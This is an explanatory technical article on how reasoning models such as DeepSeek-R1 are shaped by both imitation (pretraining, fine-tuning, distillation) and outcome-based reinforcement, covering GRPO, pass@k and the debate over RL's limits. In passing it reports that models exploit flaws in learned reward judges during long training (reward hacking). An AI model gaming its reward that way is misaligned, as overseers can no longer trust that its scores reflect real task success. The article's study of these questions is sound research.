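# How reasoning models trained on outcomes still depend on imitation

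## Imitation training and outcome training

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train reasoning models with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Imitation means learning to copy text, which is how ordinary language models are usually said to learn from human writing. Developers usually describe reasoning models as products of reinforcement learning, which does set them apart: the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers use imitation before this stage starts, often return to it between rounds of reinforcement, and use it again to pass a finished model's abilities on to smaller ones.

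*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, describes each stage of training in unusual detail, including the data and settings. Imitation training means training a model to raise the probability it assigns to given text, whether a person or a model wrote it. Outcome training means reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on the result, such as a correct final answer, and not on how the model reached it.

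### Raising the probability of given text

A language model turns text into probabilities. Given the beginning of a text, it returns a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris" and almost none on "seventeen". To produce a response, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

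$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters (671 billion in DeepSeek's case) and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can give different responses on different runs. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the model under training.

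Pretraining starts from random parameters and a very large collection of text, 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's model. At every position, training adjusts the parameters to raise the log-probability of the token that actually came next. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{pre}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|}\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

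where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of text. With the logarithm, moving a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 gains exactly as much as moving it from 0.4 to 0.8, so training has good reason to attend to things the model considers unlikely. The result of this stage is a base model. It continues text well, but nobody has yet trained it to answer questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pretraining but different data. Developers choose a much smaller set of prompts with responses, and training raises the log-probability of the response tokens given the prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that both stages weight every token equally, whatever its quality. Any preference for good text over bad therefore has to come from the choice of training text.

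The formula is also the same whether a person or another model wrote the response. Training on another model's responses is called distillation. In *How common is imitation?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) called imitation in this broad sense a dominant way of training, though people seldom think of it as imitation. For example, object recognition systems copy human labellers, and translation systems copy human translators.

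The standard complaint about imitation is that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) puts it. Where imitators do beat people, they mostly do the same things faster and more consistently. DeepSeek's researchers built R1 with a similar complaint in mind. They argue that human examples limit what a model can achieve, and that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a learner would most need to see.

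### Reinforcement on checked answers

Outcome training needs questions and a verifier, but no example solutions. The verifier is a program or model that checks whether a response is correct and so sets the reward. For mathematics, DeepSeek's verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek assembled about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The science questions are multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess earns the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

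The verifier does not evaluate the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its answer (also called a chain of thought). A separate format reward only requires the trace to be between designated tags. DeepSeek did not use learned judges for these questions because, in its experience, models exploit flaws in such judges during long training, which researchers call reward hacking.

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the software samples a group of $G$ responses from the current policy, the verifier assigns rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each response receives a score relative to its group:

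$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, usually trains a second network, about the size of the policy, to predict the reward from a half-finished response. This is hard when the response may later reverse itself. GRPO drops the second network and compares each response's reward with the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt.

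Take a group of four. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 6 or by 8. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 12 multiples of 8, and four numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 24. Suppose the policy produces these responses:

| What the response does | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the four numbers counted twice | 24 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
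| Adds 16 and 12 and forgets the overlap | 28 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Makes the same mistake in other words | 28 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Takes the multiples of 48 as the overlap | 26 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1875}\approx 0.433$, which gives the last column. Training raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the other three. Every token in a response gets the same score, so training makes the fourth response's correct counts of the multiples of 6 and of 8 less likely, along with its error.

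Leaving aside a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, GRPO maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

where $q$ is the question and $o_i$ a response. The ratio $\rho_i$ compares a response's probability under the updated parameters with its probability under the parameters that sampled it, so it starts at 1. For a response with a positive score, raising the ratio pays until it reaches $1+\varepsilon$, and after that there is nothing more to gain. The clipping is there to keep one lucky response from moving the policy too far in a single update. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement, which is a very loose limit.

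A response's group score depends on the other responses in its group. With three right answers out of four, each right one would score only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A response can also score well by reaching the right answer for bad reasons. For example, a confused response that simply reported the lowest common multiple of 6 and 8, which is also 24, would have earned full marks. If all four responses are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing about correctness from that group.

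Dividing by the standard deviation increases the scores of rare outcomes. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question, so a correct response scores +3.87 if it is the only one in its group and +1 if half the group is correct. Wang and colleagues report that some later developers, including the team behind the open OLMo 3 model, dropped the division so that questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved would carry less weight.

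Outcome training needs a verifier, and much of what people want from a machine has no good one. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it found their correctness hard to determine, and it names writing as a task where a dependable reward is hard to build. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, observes that trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice but can't in the same way help Bob work out whether he should. He draws a similar contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and fears that machine learning will favour the easily measured goal in each pair until such goals steer society. Imitating people is one proposed way to pursue the goals that are harder to measure, because people can demonstrate behaviour that nobody knows how to score. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*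 (2017), a study of simulated humanoids, gives the lack of good objective functions as a core motivation for imitation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argues that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should be aligned as well, although such agents would probably not stay competitive for long. If reasoning models still depend on imitation, they may therefore keep some of the behaviour that people can demonstrate but not measure.

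### Measuring distance and success

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Draw text from a distribution $P$, note how much more log-probability $P$ gives it than $Q$ does, and average over many draws:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The result is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when $P$ can produce an output that has zero probability under $Q$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change the result. If $P$ gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.5 each and $Q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is about 0.51 and $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is about 0.37.

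KL divergence appears in both imitation training and outcome training. Pretraining maximises the log-probability of a body of text, which minimises the KL divergence from the distribution of that text to the model's own. In outcome training, developers often subtract a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy called the reference model.

Success at questions with checkable answers has two common measures. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled response is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is. DeepSeek estimates pass@1 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, by drawing 64 responses to each question and reporting the share that are correct:

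$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 if not, and $k$ is 64. (That is pass@1 with less noise, and should not be confused with pass@64.)

If each response to a question is correct with probability $p$, independently of the rest, pass@k for that question is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. Two models with the same pass@1 on a test can have different pass@k scores. Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the others, while a second has a 50% chance on every question. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@10 of 50% and the second has a pass@10 of 99.9%. Pass@k can detect abilities that a model has but rarely shows, so it is useful for investigating whether reinforcement created an ability or only made it more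 reliable.

### From DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same base model. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1, the model meant for users, went through three intermediate checkpoints, Dev1 to Dev3.

| Model | Starts from | Training at this stage | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Random parameters | Next-token prediction on web pages and e-books | Imitation |
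| R1-Zero | V3-Base | GRPO with rewards for correct answers and format | Outcome |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of example reasoning traces, a step called cold start | Imitation |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | GRPO as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping to one language | Outcome |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them reasoning samples generated after the first round of reinforcement | Imitation |
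| R1 | Dev3 | GRPO, with learned judges of helpfulness and safety added for the last 400 of 1,700 steps | Mostly outcome |

According to DeepSeek's list of settings, both rounds of fine-tuning started from V3-Base, including the second, which produced Dev3. Wang and colleagues describe the second round as a continuation from the reinforced checkpoint, which would be Dev2, but DeepSeek is the better authority on its own training.

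R1-Zero is the purest case of outcome training in the table, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives two explanations of it that are hard to reconcile. Explaining why they skipped SFT, DeepSeek's researchers write that R1-Zero explores reasoning patterns by itself, "independent of human priors". The phrase is still in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. But in their conclusion, the researchers credit the base model. They write that the results demonstrate that "pre-trained checkpoints inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power unlock this potential.

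The two statements are consistent if "human priors" means only worked solutions that people prepared for fine-tuning, since R1-Zero had none. In the ordinary statistical sense, though, a prior is whatever a learner brings to new evidence. V3-Base brought a distribution over text, which it had learned by imitating trillions of tokens from web pages and books before it received any reward. This distribution is an imitation prior. Two questions follow: how far reinforcement can move a model from that prior, and how much imitation developers add back along the way. The first matters most for R1-Zero, because at the start of training GRPO could score only responses sampled from the imitation prior, in groups of 16.

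## Pretraining as the source of what reinforcement can reward

GRPO never gives the policy a correct solution, so the policy has to sample one before training can reward it. R1-Zero's training started from V3-Base, so it could not reward anything V3-Base would practically never write, at least until training on other questions had changed what the policy wrote.

### When every sample fails

A group of 16 wrong responses teaches the policy nothing about correctness. Since the rewards don't vary, the formula for a response's score would divide zero by zero. Software usually avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, and every score comes out as exactly zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group, "advantage" being the usual term for the score $A_i$. They write out what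 the reward contributes to the update for a question $x$ with responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=0$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make response $y_i$ more likely. Training adds up these directions, weighted by score. Here every weight is zero, so the policy doesn't even learn to avoid the 16 wrong answers it has just given. R1-Zero's format reward could still score a wrong response with proper tags higher than a wrong one without them, but that has nothing to do with the mathematics.

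How often this happens depends on the policy's success rate on the question. The chance that a group contains at least one success is the question's pass@16:

| Success rate per response | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.016% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 1.6 passes through its questions, so a typical question came up once or twice. If the policy's success rate on a question stayed at 0.1%, that question would most likely contribute nothing in the whole run. Larger groups help, but at a success rate of one in a million, it takes about 693,000 samples to have an even chance of at least one success. Practice on easier questions is more promising, because it may raise the success rate on harder ones until they start to produce a signal.

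A model with random parameters has no easier questions to start from. If it chose uniformly among 100,000 tokens, it would write a given ten-token answer on average once in $10^{50}$ attempts. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast this with AlphaZero, the board game program that learned from self-play alone, without first imitating human games as its predecessor AlphaGo had. They consider this approach impractical for language models so far, because there are too many possible responses and rewards are too rare. Even random moves in Go produce wins to learn from, because one of the two players wins every game, whereas a mathematics verifier may reject every answer a model gives.

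Before training, Cai and colleagues look for questions that would give reinforcement nothing to reward. They sample up to 256 responses to each question and record when the first correct one appears. Questions the model solves on the first try are "easy", those that take 33 to 256 tries are "frontier", and those it doesn't solve in 256 tries are "beyond". For the last two groups, they again rely on imitation, using a handful of worked examples from a stronger model.

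### How good the base model has to be

R1-Zero, which was trained from V3-Base, scored 15.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) at the start of reinforcement learning and 77.9% by the end. On a question with a 15.6% success rate, 93% of groups would contain at least one correct response, but an average of 15.6% can include questions that the model never solves.

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on weaker models. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters repeatedly failed to make meaningful gains on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and did not make good use of the extra text. Reinforcement began to produce meaningful gains with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and with DeepSeek's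 own models of 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that the success of reinforcement from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and they advise others to test it on large models.

This comparison can't separate size from pretraining, because the models also differed in what they had read. Shen and colleagues varied the two separately, in chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. Next they fine-tuned the models on synthetic reasoning traces, which were lists of possible continuations proposed by a pretrained chess model. Finally they applied GRPO to chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement, they fitted this formula:

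$$R = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}\big)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt. $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the pretrained model predicts human games it has not seen. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\text{RL}}$ the computation used for reinforcement and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. The function $f$ therefore gives performance at the reference amount, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement computation.

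Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement solved more puzzles after it. The gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement also rose with the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84 on a logarithmic scale). Pretraining loss predicted puzzle performance more closely as reinforcement increased, with the rank correlation strengthening from −0.93 at the smallest amount to −0.99 at the largest. The formula for these gains holds only over the tested range, before scores level off.

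They then repeated the test with mathematics in ordinary language, using checkpoints of a single 1-billion-parameter model after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Longer-trained checkpoints again reached higher scores and improved faster. The checkpoints were all the same size, so capacity in DeepSeek's sense can't explain the difference.

### What the training text has to contain

Pretraining loss is a crude summary because it measures how well a model predicts text in general and doesn't show which text matters. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the text completely by generating arithmetic word problems from diagrams of which quantity depends on which. They therefore knew how many operations each problem needed and could check every step of a solution. The same diagram could become a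 story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They trained models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of such problems and then applied GRPO.

In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could sometimes solve, worked best. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the model had started with almost no success. Training directly on problems far beyond the pretraining range brought no such gain, as the zero-signal argument predicts. (Whether gains like these go beyond the base model's abilities is a separate dispute.)

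A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a particular setting, B. Pretraining included problems of every length up to 20 operations in setting A, but only two-operation problems in setting B. Reinforcement then used both settings equally, at all lengths. When setting B made up none of the pretraining data, or 0.1% of it, the model failed to transfer its skill to B. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and the improvement in pass@128 reached 60%. Pretraining had to supply the basic steps in setting B, but not long solutions, because reinforcement could teach the model to combine the steps.

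The 1% threshold is specific to these tiny models and their artificial language, and shouldn't be expected to hold for web text. The dependence on pretraining is more likely to carry over, because GRPO can't reward a policy for combining basic steps that it never writes.

A nonzero success rate does not ensure that a model will gain much from reinforcement. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models with 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

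The difference came from how the models worked before reinforcement began. Gandhi and colleagues counted four behaviours in the responses: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach, setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already did all four far more often than Llama. To test whether this mattered, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours. Llama then matched or beat Qwen under reinforcement.

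Two controls support this result. Priming with an empty trace, or with placeholder text as long as the real traces, left Llama at roughly 30–35%, so longer responses alone didn't help. Priming with traces that showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct ones. Llama had learned a way of working from the examples, which reinforcement could then strengthen when it led to correct answers. When the examples contained all four behaviours, checking and backtracking grew stronger during reinforcement and the other two faded.

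Priming is a kind of cold start, but the researchers also got the effect with training closer to ordinary pretraining. They searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. From it they built two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviours and one nearly free of them, and continued Llama's pretraining on each. Only the rich set brought Llama up to Qwen's level after reinforcement. A larger Qwen model had rewritten the documents in both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, so Llama was partly imitating Qwen. The rewriting alone can't explain the gain, though, because the control set didn't produce it. Gandhi and colleagues warn that other tasks may require other behaviours.

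### Mid-training

Many developers now supply such text deliberately, in a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement that follow). The model usually still learns by predicting the next token, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text that resembles the tasks to come. Zhang and colleagues suggest mid-training as a likely reason Qwen models respond to reinforcement so much better than Llama models. They cite work in which Llama models caught up after mid-training on structured reasoning text.

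They also tested how to divide a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. They counted one question with six sampled responses as equal in compute to 20,480 tokens of mid-training. Giving reinforcement a fifth of the compute produced the best pass@1 on problems of the trained length. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a larger share for reinforcement did better, but combining it with some mid-training still beat reinforcement alone by 10.8%.

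*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining a full-sized model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-training it on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, question answering and other selected text. The team deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces in mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. The result is still called a base model. A researcher who applies reinforcement learning directly to it skips the fine-tuning stage, but the model has already learned to imitate reasoning traces.

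### Reasoning that other models wrote

According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the web pages used to pretrain V3-Base contained a lot of mathematics and code. The researchers infer that the model saw a significant volume of reasoning traces, and they credit this exposure with enabling it to produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement can pick out the good ones. DeepSeek says it put no synthetic data into the pretraining, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have learned from those models indirectly, which would be a kind of distillation even if DeepSeek didn't intend it.

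A model-written solution in the training data could teach a way of reasoning without giving away the answer to any test question. DeepSeek's filter was designed to catch leaked test questions, not model-written solutions to other problems. It removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek concedes that the filter misses paraphrases.

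Leaked test questions can also make the results of reinforcement hard to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that, when mid-training data contains the test questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can work as well as real ones. The model can then hardly be learning to solve the problems from the reward. For their own experiments applying reinforcement directly to the base model, they removed overlaps between the reinforcement questions and the earlier training text, which they could do because they had all of that text.

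To control for the possibility that its base models had copied reasoning models, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model by DeepSeek's account. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those questions did not exist when Alibaba trained the model.

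The control shows that reinforcement can improve a model that never saw o1's output. But DeepSeek gives no score for the base model before reinforcement, so part of the gap could arise because the instruct version is a weak baseline. The model's release date rules out text from o1 but not step-by-step solutions from people or from older models such as GPT-4. V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, so the OpenAI answers in its training text probably came from ordinary chat models as well. Base models with cut-off dates after o1's release could have trained on its output.

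Qwen2-Math-7B also weakens DeepSeek's argument about size. It has 7 billion parameters, like the model that had failed to improve on AIME, but it did improve, plausibly because it specialises in mathematics and so started with more of the relevant material.

### How developers divide the computation

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the later supplement on R1 list costs in hours on the same type of chip, Nvidia's H800, so the two can be added up:

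| Stage | GPU hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base: pretraining | 2,664,000 | 90.9% |
| V3-Base: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 4.1% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.4% |
| Creating data for R1's fine-tuning | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.4% |

Turning V3-Base into R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the total. That slightly overstates the compute used for outcome training, because R1's share includes supervised fine-tuning. The pretraining figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

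A stage that takes few hours of computation can still matter a great deal. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% with 3.4% of the computation. But pretraining and reinforcement also differ in how much information they supply. R1-Zero's training graded about 5.3 million responses (10,400 steps of 512), and each correctness grade only marked a response as right or wrong. V3-Base's pretraining supplied a target at every one of 14.8 trillion tokens. At least early on, reinforcement seems to select among things that the model could mostly already write.

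Post-training has since grown relative to pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on a successor model, puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost, compared with 5.5% for R1-Zero and R1 together. The report attributes the weakness of open models on hard tasks to too little post-training. Olmo 3's largest version took about 47 days of base training and 9 days of post-training. Its developers then continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. Based on their chip counts and training days, this extension alone used about 11% as much GPU time as base training.

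From their chess formula, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate that the best share for reinforcement rises with the total budget, from about 20% when a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to 28% when a 680-million-parameter model is. With small budgets, it is best to spend nearly everything on pretraining, because extra reinforcement can't make up for a weak start. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which adds supervised fine-tuning to the calculation, also gives pretraining the largest share, but finds that reinforcement's best share first rises with the budget and then falls. The two results are compatible if the chess experiments cover only the rising part, but neither gives the right split for a frontier model. The analytical model also implies that better pretraining makes it worthwhile to spend a larger fraction of the fine-tuning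 budget on reinforcement. A developer who wants to rely more on outcome training therefore has a reason to improve the imitation that comes before it.

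## What reinforcement changes in the base model

GRPO can strengthen only what the policy already writes occasionally, but that alone doesn't show how far the policy has moved by the end of training. To produce R1-Zero's gains on AIME, reinforcement may have taught the model to solve problems that V3-Base couldn't, or it may have made the model reliably solve problems that V3-Base solved only once in six tries or once in a thousand. Since 2025, researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by giving both models many attempts at the same problem, and later by moving single tokens from one model to the other.

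### Many attempts at the same problem

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the debate by comparing Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on mathematics questions. If reinforcement creates abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model however many attempts both get. The trained models did solve more with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then passed them on every benchmark, somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

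Curves cross like this when training makes a model very good at most questions and worse at a few. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten questions, and reinforcement raises eight of them to 90% and lowers the other two to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 72%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 80%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern, with more questions at success rates near 1 and more at exactly 0 after training. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

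They concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths all exist already in the base models, which therefore set an upper bound. (NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made Yue and colleagues' paper a runner-up for its best paper award.) This is a stronger claim than the crossing curves support alone, and it has two further pieces of evidence. On AIME 2024, the problems that the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model solved. And the base model found the trained model's responses unsurprising, as measured by perplexity:

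$$\text{PPL}=\left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $p_t$ is the probability the base model gives to token $t$, so a perplexity of 1 means the base model gave every token a probability of 1. The trained model's responses had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's responses.

The perplexity test covered only two problems, and perplexity is an average, so it is poor at detecting rare decisions. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 1% to each of ten tokens in a 2,000-token response and 100% to each of the rest. The response's perplexity is about 1.02, close to the minimum of 1, but the chance that the base model makes all ten choices is one in $10^{20}$. This hardly matters if the ten tokens only affect wording, but if the solution depends on them, the base model will almost never produce that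 solution.

Some correct answers may also be guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that reinforcement promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses, a change that a count of correct final answers would miss. Yue and colleagues had partly addressed this concern by reading the responses to AIME 2024 problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. The samples are tiny, but they don't suggest that the base model relied more on guessing. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test case.

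Even if the base model limits what reinforcement can achieve, reinforcement did not come close to that limit. Yue and colleagues trained one model with six different algorithms, and pass@1 always ended up more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's reasoning traces stayed clearly above its base model at every number of attempts they allowed.

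### Longer training and harder questions

One reply is that such training runs stop too early, often after a few hundred steps. For *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer, using about 16,000 GPU hours, or three weeks on 32 chips. The training set had 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically reset the reference model, which kept the training from stalling. *Scaling Up RL* reports average gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

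These are gains in average scores, which nobody disputed, and they don't show whether the model solved any problem that its starting model couldn't. The puzzle figure is also inflated, because part of what the model learned was the answer format. The starting model had failed even easy arithmetic because it put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. On the harder puzzle categories, training often produced no meaningful progress, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding more fine-tuning data. Here too, imitation came before reinforcement, since the starting model had been distilled from R1's reasoning.

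Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both camps are right about different phases of training. They calculate how one round of GRPO-style training moves the logit $z_v$ of an option $v$, meaning the raw score that the model converts into a probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v]=\eta\,\pi(v)\left[(1-\pi(v))\,A(v)-\sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)\,A(u)\right]$$

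Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi(v)$ is the option's current probability, and $A(v)$ is its score relative to the group. If the score is reward minus average reward, the bracket reduces to how much better $v$ does than the policy's average. The factor $\pi(v)$ in front matters more, because an option the policy rarely chooses hardly moves, however good it is.

Their illustration has three options: a familiar one that earns some reward, a rare one that earns more, and a familiar one that earns nothing. With invented numbers, it works out as follows (the push is $\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v]$ divided by $\eta$):

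| Option | Average reward | Probability early on | Push early on | Probability later | Push later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and fairly good | 0.6 | 0.50 | +0.145 | 0.97 | −0.002 |
| Rare and best | 1.0 | 0.01 | +0.007 | 0.02 | +0.008 |
| Familiar and useless | 0 | 0.49 | −0.152 | 0.01 | −0.006 |

Early on, nearly all the probability moves from the useless option to the fairly good one. A researcher who stops at this point sees a model that has narrowed. The fairly good option becomes the below-average choice only when the useless one has almost gone, and the best option then starts to gain on it.

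The second phase depends on the rare option earning more than the familiar one. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 gives the same reward to two methods that both always work, so the argument applies only where the familiar method sometimes fails. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary GRPO did not visibly reach the second phase, because the variety of the model's output collapsed and did not recover. A variant that only pushes down below-average responses did better, solving 20 of the 30 problems of AIME 2025 with 256 attempts at each, while the base model and the GRPO model each solved 14. Ordinary GRPO also made the model worse outside mathematics, lowering its pass@256 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 100% to 90.6%. With 256 attempts, almost any spread of guesses includes the right option, so the trained model must have settled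 firmly on wrong answers to the questions it missed.

Cai and colleagues made the most direct attempt to expand the set of problems a model can solve, by focusing training on questions it rarely or never solves. Across five models, their curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by half a point. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed in 256 attempts, but failed 38 others that the starting models had solved.

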